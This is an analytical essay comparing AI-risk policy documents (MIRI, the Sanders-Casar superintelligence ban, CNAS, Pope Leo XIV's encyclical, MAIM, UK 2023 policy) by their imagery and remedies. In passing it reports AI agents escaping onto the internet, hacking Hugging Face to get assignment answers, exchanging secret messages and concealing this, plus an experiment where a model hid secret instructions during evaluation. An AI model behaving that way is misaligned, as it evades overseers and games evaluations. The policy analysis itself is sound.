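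The word "nonhuman" in the news report is Ahmed's. ControlAI's own imagery appears in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (The Spectator, 2026), written by a member of the group. It opens with "the spectre of superintelligent AI" hanging over humanity, an echo of the first line of the *Communist Manifesto*. The writer claims that AI systems are becoming threats in themselves, separately from the people who use them. The example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release and that can find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system without human direction.

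Most of the article is about the speed of AI progress. It compares the British government in 2026 with governments in February 2020, which watched the low number of Covid cases when they should have watched how fast it was doubling. The length of the tasks that AI can complete alone is doubling every few months, and many experts expect superintelligence within two to five years. The article blames ministers for losing their nerve. It recommends that the government begin by saying openly that superintelligence is a security risk "of the highest order", and end by preventing its development in Britain and building an international coalition to prohibit it everywhere. The House of Lords had already held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of which touched on an international moratorium.

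Restating the article's claims literally reveals a gap in its argument that the same exercise doesn't reveal in MIRI's essay. "AI can now carry out cyberattacks alone, and its abilities are growing exponentially" is a good reason to test models, restrict access to the most dangerous ones and repair software quickly. It doesn't follow that people will lose control of AI altogether. To support that further claim, the article cites Nobel laureates and company heads who warn of extinction, but it doesn't explain why they think control would fail. Readers have to look for that explanation in MIRI's work or a similar source.

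### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The sponsors of the American bill talked mainly about control. When they announced it on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office described a recent escape at OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. One read "We should obey collective". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The messages make AI seem more alien than anything Sanders says in his own voice.

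Three weeks later, when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Sanders said that "when you are racing towards a cliff", you hit the brakes. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that he compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear accident and a global pandemic. The cliff and the reactor are dangers with no aims of their own. In an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he used no metaphor when he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control".

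The bill turns these fears into tests of what a system can do. Its definition of superintelligence became narrower between the announcement and the introduction. The early summary included systems that only match human performance, but the introduced version, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), requires a system to outperform people in most domains or tasks.

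However, the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers by getting round restrictions, deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping somebody design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

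| What the bill covers | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Permanent ban |
| Systems with a precursor trait | Any one of six listed traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying them |
| Advanced AI | Training used 10²⁵ or more operations | Immediate pause until a new Department of AI has staff and clear rules; developers and sellers then need a charter |

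None of these tests depends on whether a system has a mind or wants anything. The weapons trait concerns what a person might do with the AI, which treats it as a dangerous tool. The traits of deceiving people and modifying itself come closer to the alien frame, but an inspector could still test for them without settling that question. The EU's AI Act also uses the figure of 10²⁵ operations, as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk". There it triggers duties to test and report, so the figure alone does not commit anyone to a pause.

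The bill's sponsors blame "AI oligarchs" and Big Tech executives. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could receive what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". This duty makes sense if officials find a system before anyone switches it on, or if they can still destroy one that is running. If MIRI's researchers are right that "the ASI has you", officials would be too late to destroy a running system.

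Without the metaphor, the sponsors' case is roughly that companies admit they do not fully understand or control their systems and are making them more powerful anyway. That supports a pause until there are enforceable rules. A permanent ban would also require the claim that nobody will ever learn to control a superintelligence, or that the benefits would never justify the risk. MIRI's researchers don't go that far, since they would lift their ban once scientists agreed that it was safe. But they think domestic oversight in the United States would not suffice even if a few allies copied it, and the bill would only direct the government to pursue international agreements.

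Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to the bill on similar grounds. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He could accept everything Sanders says about companies losing control and still object to the ban for these reasons.

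Reason objects instead that the precursor traits cover AI already in use. The sponsors themselves said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On a plain reading, the ban would cover the leading companies' current systems. The sponsors may intend this, because a system that speeds up AI research could lead to superintelligence before a regulator notices. But the bill would then forbid many systems that few people would call alien minds. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It would keep the first trait and drop much of the rest.

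### Other combinations of description and remedy

In early 2024, a report that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI used a different comparison and proposed severe limits. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report*, it claimed that advanced AI is creating new risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. Its two main concerns were that someone might steal advanced AI from American companies and use it against the United States, and that the companies might lose control of it. The report warned that a loss of control "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species", in a passage that MIRI quotes.

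They blamed competition between the leading laboratories. They proposed starting with interim safeguards, including export controls on the chips and other supplies that advanced AI requires, and using the time gained to build government expertise. A new agency would then regulate AI in the United States, and the government would try to extend the system to other countries. They also wanted Congress to ban training above a certain level of computing power and to require a licence for less powerful but still advanced systems.

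Comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction treats it as something without aims. The report's concern about theft rests on the Promethean assumption that a thief could use the AI successfully. Unlike the alien comparison, the weapon comparison also brings in familiar rules, such as licences, export controls and inspections. Without the metaphors, the report warns that AI could help to kill very large numbers of people, that rivals could steal it and that its makers could lose control of it. These warnings still justify the security measures and licences. The ceiling on training depends on the more technical claim that computing power is a good enough guide to danger.

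In Congress, too, the alien metaphor accompanies a bill that contains no ban. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, sets aside AI "as a tool in human hands" and warns that it may become a "creature" with its own objectives. The office adds that the last new intelligence to appear on Earth was our own species, and that the Neanderthals fared badly. This uses the alien metaphor as clearly as anything in MIRI's essay. The bill would instead fund research grants and set up a federal programme to monitor AI systems for ambition, self-preservation and similar traits.

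Brad Sherman's office developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The difference in remedy can therefore hardly come from a milder view of the danger. The office gives a more practical reason, noting that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 never happened and that no future pause is likely. The alien frame may have made the problem seem urgent, but a judgement about what Congress would accept seems to have shaped the remedy.

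Descriptions of AI as alien or uncontrollable also accompany other kinds of policy. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian who often says that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", endorsed ControlAI's campaign. According to Ahmed, he has also called for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which would treat AI as a product. Ian Hogarth, an investor who warned of "God-like AI" in 2023, later chaired a British government body that tests models. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would provide for a study of whether AI might escape human control. The text on Congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the options if superintelligence seems likely, which would put such a system under state ownership rather than ban it.

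These examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often alien descriptions accompany bans or strict limits. But they show that describing AI as alien doesn't always lead to a ban, and that strict limits don't always start from such a description.

### Does the ban depend on the metaphor?

The strongest case for a ban needs no metaphor and does not need a 90% chance of extinction. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if companies carry on, *r* the chance that remains under a ban, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the ban, including any benefits lost. Leaving other considerations aside, the ban is worth having if:

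(p − r) × H > C

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, once put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and has since said that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. If the lower figure is right and banning superintelligence would halve the risk, a ban would save an expected 400 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, even without counting future generations. The case for a ban is stronger still because extinction is permanent, while a government could repeal a ban that it later found too cautious.

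The disagreements concern different terms in the formula. Marcus's complaint about a unilateral ban is partly about *r*, because a ban in one country may leave the danger nearly as great. Casar's hope that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs" belongs in *C*, and is presumably one reason he stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. The objection to the alien imagery is about *p*.

According to this objection, every step of MIRI's argument is a forecast, and people who know the field well disagree about it. The two most disputed steps are that superintelligence will pursue goals of its own and that developers will fail to choose those goals. But a new species has goals of its own, and a summoned demon disobeys in almost every story about demons, so readers who accept either picture have accepted both steps before they see any evidence. Phrases such as "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies"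 have the same effect because they present a prediction as if it were a property of the technology.

MIRI's researchers list "overreliance on analogies" among the common errors in thinking about AI, and say that people should model it on its own terms because an intelligent machine is something new. They mostly have in mind reassuring analogies, such as the assumption that AI must behave like either an ordinary machine or a person. But their own essay uses many analogies too. Besides the species and the demon, it compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb and to a modern army facing one from the 11th century, and people to the horses that were turned into glue after the car arrived.

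They admit that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want or do. Their better reply is that this uncertainty does not make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as a lottery player who may win or lose does not have a 50% chance of winning. Most goals that an AI might have leave no room for human beings, they argue, so a bad outcome is more likely.

Developers train an AI to make some outcomes more likely than others, so its goals are not drawn at random as in a lottery. The dispute is over how much training helps, which the lottery comparison cannot answer. The researchers rely instead on their earlier claim that training shapes behaviour without reliably shaping goals, which they support with the comparison with evolution and experiments on deceptive models. In one of these experiments, Anthropic's researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training, and it kept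 them hidden while people evaluated it.

The escape at OpenAI in July could support either side. The agents got round restrictions and concealed it, much as one would expect from MIRI's argument. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so correction was also slow. But Hugging Face detected the intruder and contained it, so correction did not fail. MIRI's researchers can answer that containing a weak system reveals little about a much stronger one, in which case even a long run of successful containment would do little to reassure them. They say they would need a theory connecting how an AI behaves in training with how it behaves once it has real power, and that researchers are nowhere near having one.

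## Documents that treat AI as a Promethean power in human hands

MIRI's researchers expect that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. Many others who write for governments assume that somebody will control advanced AI, and argue about who that should be and how fast they should get there. They often turn to old stories about people who reach for the powers of the gods. A Washington think tank uses one such story to urge the United States further ahead of China, while the Pope uses another to urge everybody to slow down.

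### Stolen fire and the American lead

*Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS published in April 2025, compares AI to nuclear energy and space travel rather than directly to fire. It says that harnessing nuclear energy and travelling into space, like Prometheus's theft, "demonstrated god-like power", and that AI fits "squarely in the same category". In the paper's account, all three technologies change the human condition, an idea that comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the ability to destroy itself, and rockets let people leave the Earth. AI would transform warfare, the power of the state, human genetics and the risk of catastrophe.

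The comparison includes Prometheus's theft of fire but leaves out the punishments that followed, the eagle that eats his liver and the opening of Pandora's jar. It presents the theft as one of the "achievements for the whole of humanity", though rival superpowers carried it out. The recommendations tie the power much more clearly to one country, calling for the United States to expand its lead over China as aggressively as it can.

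CNAS bases its call for an American lead on its judgement of China rather than on the Promethean myth. It thinks that technologies so closely tied to human progress give superpowers a strong reason to cooperate, as the Americans and Soviets did in space. But it rates the potential for cooperation with China as negligible on state power, low on military norms and genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. If China will not cooperate, CNAS argues, even a rough balance between the two countries is dangerous, because neither could risk keeping higher standards than the other. It concludes that the United States needs the largest lead it can get. CNAS responds to the fear that a race will make AI less safe by arguing that the race has already begun and that there is no better feasible alternative.

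CNAS's advice about risk also depends on its view of China. Many developing countries suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from making full use of AI, and China has encouraged this suspicion. American warnings about human extinction therefore lose the United States support abroad. CNAS also considers China's poor safety culture the most likely source of a catastrophe, so it thinks getting other countries to use American AI may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. For these reasons, it wants American diplomats to emphasize AI's benefits, "focusing less on risks".

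The paper warns that AI agents could get out of control, as the Russian cyberattack NotPetya did in 2017 when it spread around the world and came back to hit Russia. It recommends more diplomacy on AI in armies and in nuclear command, and quieter diplomacy on AI safety. It also says the government should set up a President's Council on AI and join with allies in a fund for democratic uses of technology, equal to 15% of what China is thought to spend each year on technology for authoritarian control. None of its seven recommendations would forbid any kind of AI.

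The nuclear precedent weakens the case for a strategy of staying ahead. CNAS itself notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage was brief and that a decades-long stalemate followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. If AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons, the United States should expect a brief lead and prepare for the rough balance that CNAS most wants to avoid. A lead in AI may last longer because AI can help build better AI, but that is a reason to think AI is unlike nuclear weapons.

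### The Tower of Babel

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution and the Church now faced another one, involving AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his AI encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on 15 May 2026. That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and employers.

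Leo calls for robust regulation and slower development. A summary from the Vatican's human development department says he contrasts two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem. Humanity can build its civilisation on the principles of technology and progress alone, or it can put the dignity of the person at the centre.

In the book of Genesis, people who all speak one language start to build a tower to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves. God sees it and says that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". He confuses their language so that they cannot understand one another, and they abandon the work. The image is Promethean in the sense used here because the tower has no wishes of its own and the power belongs to its builders. Babel suits a call to slow down better than the Greek myth does, because God stops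 the builders before they finish, whereas Zeus reacts after Prometheus has stolen the fire.

But the Babel story could support other policies. The builders have no competitor, and they are so powerful because all of humanity is working on one project. A reader who took this seriously might object to a single worldwide AI laboratory, which people sometimes propose as the solution to an AI race, and might even prefer several countries to work separately.

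The story of Jerusalem can also be read in more than one way. In the book of Nehemiah, the inhabitants repair the city wall after their exile, many of them working on the stretch in front of their own houses. This fits a technology that serves ordinary people and that they build together. But an official could also use the story to argue for a crash programme, because the builders are threatened by hostile neighbours, work with a weapon in one hand, and finish in 52 days.

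The encyclical's summary also shows why the word "tool" is a poor guide to policy. Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, told G7 leaders in June 2024 that AI is above all a tool and that its benefits and harms depend on how people use it, which puts responsibility mainly on users. The summary describes the better choice as "reducing technical progress to an instrument". In this account, technical progress will be an instrument only if people make it one, and otherwise it may end up guiding them. Governments then have a reason to regulate the technology itself and to slow it down until they can direct it. The AI Act also presents being a tool as a requirement for AI when it says that AI should "serve as a tool for people". An analyst who classified all three as tool metaphors would miss this difference and might expect Leo to want much lighter rules than he does.

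Leo describes the power as belonging to humanity in general, and he fears the temptation to treat progress as sufficient in itself. No country appears in the summary as a rival that will build the tower first.

### An accelerationist who dislikes Prometheus

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, wants AI to develop as fast as possible, but he treats the myth of Prometheus as a story that pessimists tell, along with the claims that technology takes jobs and ruins the environment. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he complains that the myth "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. Hagy (2023), reporting on the manifesto for *Fortune*, took him to mean that people must get past their fear of the myth.

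He is Promethean in Dryzek's sense, since he has unlimited confidence in technology. He doesn't object to myths in general, as elsewhere in the manifesto he calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance with which alchemists hoped to turn cheap metals into gold. The stone makes its owner rich and, unlike Prometheus's fire, isn't stolen from gods who then take revenge.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," Andreessen wants inventors and free markets to hold the power of AI. The danger he describes is fear of AI, because he expects the technology to save lives and regards a death it could have prevented as "a form of murder" by those who held it back. He sees the state's main duty as not interfering.

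Andreessen and CNAS both want the United States to move quickly, though Andreessen treats Prometheus as a bad dream and CNAS names him in its report's title. Leo uses a similar myth as a warning, much as Andreessen says pessimists do. Coding these documents only for the presence of a myth about godlike power would therefore reveal very little about what Andreessen, CNAS or Leo wants.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

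Robert Oppenheimer, whom Andreessen lists as a nightmare, directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. American officials have since proposed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that included the laboratory, as a model for AI.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission published its *Final Report* in 2021. In the opening letter, its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, call AI "the most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity". They also fear that hostile states will use AI tools as weapons, and they insist that the United States must win the competition with China.

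The commission asked for $40 billion for AI research, which it called a modest down payment, and about $35 billion to bring chip-making back to the United States, because a single plant 110 miles from China produced most of the world's best chips. It expected hundreds of billions more in federal spending. Its precedent was President Eisenhower's interstate highways, which cost $10 billion in 1956. The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may order the use of nuclear weapons.

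NSCAI used the plainest tool language while calling for a state-backed race. The following year, Congress provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. Pandemic shortages and fears for Taiwan had made that spending popular, so it is hard to say how much the commission contributed.

Another body that advises Congress went further in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

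The commissioners define AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They want Congress to give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give supplies for the project a "DX Rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, so manufacturers would have to fill its orders first. This is close to a policy of national champions, a term the British government has used more openly. The commissioners also ask for a task force to limit China's access to advanced technologies.

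"Acquiring" is the most Promethean word in the recommendation because it treats AGI as something a country can possess. Without the historical comparison, the recommendation is for the government to pay companies to build something smarter than any human before China does. This may be a good idea if the government can then direct what they build. The recommendation gives no reason to think it can, though MIRI's researchers would say that this is the only question that matters. It also attaches no safety conditions to the money.

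The proposal fit existing political preferences in Washington. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. The Manhattan Project comparison may have made these preferences sound more heroic.

The history of that project is less encouraging. Its founders feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near building one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for this reason, and almost nobody followed him. Soviet spies were also sending home details of the design before the Americans had used the bomb. In 1946 Oppenheimer and others proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, an idea closer to MIRI's draft treaty than to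 the commissioners' programme.

### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, also invokes the Manhattan Project. It describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to that project. But it doesn't call for AGI, and the programme it sets up looks more like a very large research service.

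The Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the original Manhattan Project, must build a platform that combines its supercomputers with the federal government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents will test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them. It also told the secretary to look into laboratories where AI directs robots to carry out experiments.

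Companies and universities may take part under research agreements. The government will vet the platform's users and apply its rules on secrecy and exports. These measures control access to a valuable resource, and the order does not forbid any kind of AI.

The order's comparison to the Manhattan Project conveys the same urgency, but the order lacks that project's secrecy, enemy and funding. The White House does not name a rival, and the order asks officials to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad. It also has no defined budget, as Scientific American pointed out, and it came during massive cuts to research grants. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars.

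The mission also shares its name with Genesis, the book of the Bible that contains the Tower of Babel. The order doesn't explain the name, which may simply mean a beginning. Still, the overlap is a reason for caution in predicting policies from their mythology, because the same book can supply the name for an American push to dominate AI and the image for the Pope's objection to unrestrained progress.

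### Nuclear deterrence as a reason not to race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear rival states as much as CNAS does, but they reject a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Schmidt had earlier chaired NSCAI, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. The country could use the system to dominate everyone else if it kept control, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals also have the means to stop the project. Spies could steal information about a training run, hackers could corrupt the run, and in the last resort missiles could destroy the data centre. Each country knows this, so the paper concludes that each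 has good reason not to try for superintelligence alone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear which actions would bring which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and let other countries see more of what their AI projects are doing.

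They object to a Manhattan Project for much the same reason. Nobody could hide a programme of that size, they argue, so China would have time to sabotage it or start its own, and an attempt to end the rivalry would make it worse. They also reject a hands-off policy, because it would let dangerous capabilities spread, and a moratorium, because they do not think countries could verify or enforce it.

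Their strategy still includes a good deal of competition. It calls for the United States to build advanced chips at home, because its supply depends so heavily on Taiwan, and to make more use of AI in its armed forces. It also calls for governments to track the most powerful chips as they track nuclear materials, and to protect the files that contain advanced models, so that terrorists and other "rogue actors" cannot get them.

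The nuclear comparison supports this strategy less than it appears to. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if the other used its weapons, whereas under MAIM a country threatens to attack while its rival is still building a system. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an observer can only guess how close a training run is to superintelligence. A country might mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for domination and attack too early, or it might wait until it is too late.

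*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising and says it has the advantage over racing of slowing down both sides. But it also warns that deterrence probably would not stop progress for good and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, countries could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

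Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Yudkowsky wanted countries to be willing to bomb data centres, but for a different reason. He thinks no country could use a superintelligence for its own ends, while they think one might and that its rivals would never allow it.

### Does a rival predict a race?

The documents differ in what they fear as well as in their imagery.

| Document | Image | Who should hold the power | Rival or temptation | What the state should do |
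|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | A powerful tool | The United States and its allies | China | Fund research and chip factories |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Prometheus as a nightmare | Inventors and markets | Fear of technology | Stay out of the way |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | The Manhattan Project | The United States | China | Pay companies to build AGI; restrict China's access to technology |
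| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nuclear deterrence | No country alone | Rival states and terrorists | Deter bids for dominance; control chips; build them at home |
| CNAS | Stolen fire | The United States | China | Extend the lead; fund democratic uses |
| White House | The Manhattan Project | The United States | None named | Build a research platform |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | The Tower of Babel | Humanity as a whole | Progress as the only guide | Regulate firmly; slow development |

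These documents are better grouped by the rival they name than by their metaphors for AI. The three that urge the United States to beat China all name China as the danger, but they describe AI variously as a tool, as stolen fire and as the object of a new Manhattan Project. Leo, who wants slower development, warns about a temptation that could affect any country.

Part of this result is true by definition, however. A race requires a rival, so a coder who finds the word "race" will record both a rival and a recommendation to compete. The Genesis order, for example, names no other country, but "dominance" has to be over someone. The order fits the pattern if the coder counts this as a rival, and is an exception otherwise. In a fairer test, coders would read each document with its recommendations hidden and judge whether the rest describes another country as a threat.

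Policy documents cite rival states as a reason to develop AI faster, to negotiate or to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe rival states as a serious threat but conclude that nobody should try to win outright. The Gladstone report warned of foreign powers stealing American AI but still recommended a legal limit on training. MIRI's draft treaty treats China as a partner whose cooperation is essential.

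The recommendations seem to depend on what the authors expect the rival to do and whether they think the winner could control the AI it built. CNAS doubts that China would cooperate and assumes that a lead would be worth having. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to respond to any bid for dominance with sabotage. MIRI's researchers think that victory would be fatal for the winner too, which gives both countries a reason to sign an agreement. Evidence could change these views about China's intentions and about AI. Someone who learned that China was ready to accept inspections, for example, could change the recommendations while keeping the Promethean language.

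The kind of institution also matters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a legal duty to report on the risks of trade with China, so its members could be expected to mention China. The Pope leads a church with members in both countries and has no data centres of his own to favour. Either might have favoured the same policy without using the image of a rival or a tower.

Andreessen gave the state a larger role when he emphasized competition with China. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published four months before the manifesto, he argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it, and he wanted American companies, scientists and government to work together to win. The manifesto mentions autocratic rivals only in passing and gives the government almost no part. He is equally impatient in both texts, and he complains about the myth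 of Prometheus in both. Two texts by one man cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a rival may have more to do with who leads the development of AI than with how fast people want it to go.

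## Official texts that warn of losing control

British ministers have given speeches about losing control of AI, and official texts in the EU, California and China name it as a risk. Governments that issue such warnings usually ask developers to test their models, report accidents and give officials access, but they rarely forbid anything. This pattern is easiest to follow in Britain in 2023, because ministers there published something at nearly every step.

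### From "God-like AI" to "issues of control"

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness. The principles had no legal force, and ministers planned no new legislation at first. Earlier that month, ministers had accepted advice from Patrick Vallance, the outgoing chief scientific adviser, to regulate new technologies with a "light touch", Computer Weekly reported.

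The white paper is mostly about growth and public services, but a box on monitoring risk gives "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of something very harmful but improbable. Ministers proposed that a central team monitor such risks, and added that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". British policy therefore mentioned existential risk before Ian Hogarth wrote about godlike machines, but the rules had not changed as a result.

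Hogarth (2023) had backed more than 50 AI start-ups when he wrote *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* for the *Financial Times* in April. He thought the term AGI failed to convey the enormity of what companies were trying to build, a computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He warned that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could destroy the human race.

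The word "God-like" explains why Hogarth thought the matter so urgent, but he took his remedies from other comparisons. He likened godlike AI to experiments on dangerous viruses, which governments regulate strictly and have sometimes halted, and narrower AI to new drugs, which need trials and approval. He also imagined "The Island", an isolated, highly secure facility where experts would try to build godlike AI. Trying to build it elsewhere would be illegal, and nothing could leave the Island for sale until it was provably safe. His precedent was Cern, the European physics laboratory, which governments run together without a profit motive.

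That April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its job was "accelerating the UK's capability" in this kind of AI, which is close to supporting a national champion. By June, Hogarth was its chair. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, its emphasis had shifted to safety research before an international summit later that year, and AI companies had promised it early access to their models.

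The June announcement mentions neither godlike AI nor the Island. In it, Hogarth calls AI safety "under-resourced". He had made the same complaint in the essay, where he calculated that only 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment (making AI do what people intend). The government acted on that complaint but did not take up his proposal to outlaw private attempts to build godlike AI, which was the leading companies' stated aim. Hogarth had also urged politicians to question AI executives under oath, but ministers relied on the companies' goodwill.

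If dramatic language changed British policy in 2023, the taskforce's turn towards safety is the most likely example. But it is hard to credit Hogarth's essay alone. More than 1,800 people had already signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, and ministers may have paid more attention to them than to Hogarth.

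In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted this statement and said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He told people not to lose sleep over it, since some experts thought it would never happen. Britain's policy was "not to rush to regulate", because, he argued, nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he did not want AI companies "marking their own homework", so the government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

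MIRI's researchers also start from the fact that nobody fully understands these systems, but conclude that nobody should build a superintelligent one. Sunak's policy makes sense if tests will reveal a serious danger in time to act on it; otherwise, MIRI has the better argument. The two sides could agree with every warning in the speech and still disagree about whether tests will reveal the danger in time.

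The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, released with the speech, describes two ways of losing control. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might actively seek influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to get past human countermeasures. Only the second resembles the alien frame, since the first could happen with a tool that people have come to depend on.

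The officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and said the paper was not government policy. They described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. Campaigners for a ban also worry about a permanent harm, but the harm they mean is human extinction.

A week later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park and agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Where Sunak had spoken of losing control completely, it refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", though it keeps the word "catastrophic". The signatories affirmed that companies building the most advanced systems have a strong responsibility to test them, and encouraged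 those companies to be open about their plans. They created no legal duties, and agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation, a term used in the white paper.

The law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists the new institute's three functions as testing advanced systems, doing safety research, and passing information between governments and others. The institute could find a model dangerous but had no power to keep it off the market.

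Over those eight months, ministers' warnings became much stronger, then weakened when other governments had to sign them. Ministers remained just as reluctant to legislate, but Britain gained a public body able to examine the most advanced models. In March, only the companies could do so.

### The extinction statement in Brussels

Six weeks before Sunak's speech, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the same statement about extinction to the European Parliament. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, a global scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and access for AI start-ups to Europe's public supercomputers. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the extinction statement existed, so the statement cannot have inspired it. Giving start-ups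 access to supercomputers would, if anything, speed up AI development.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) warn that stories about AI catastrophe are creating "political lock-in effects". Lock-in usually means that early choices become hard to reverse. Their examples include von der Leyen's speech; SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill; and the EU's choice of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of extinction, to help lead the drafting of its code of practice. The critics they cite fear that speculative dangers will take attention and money away from present ones, such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

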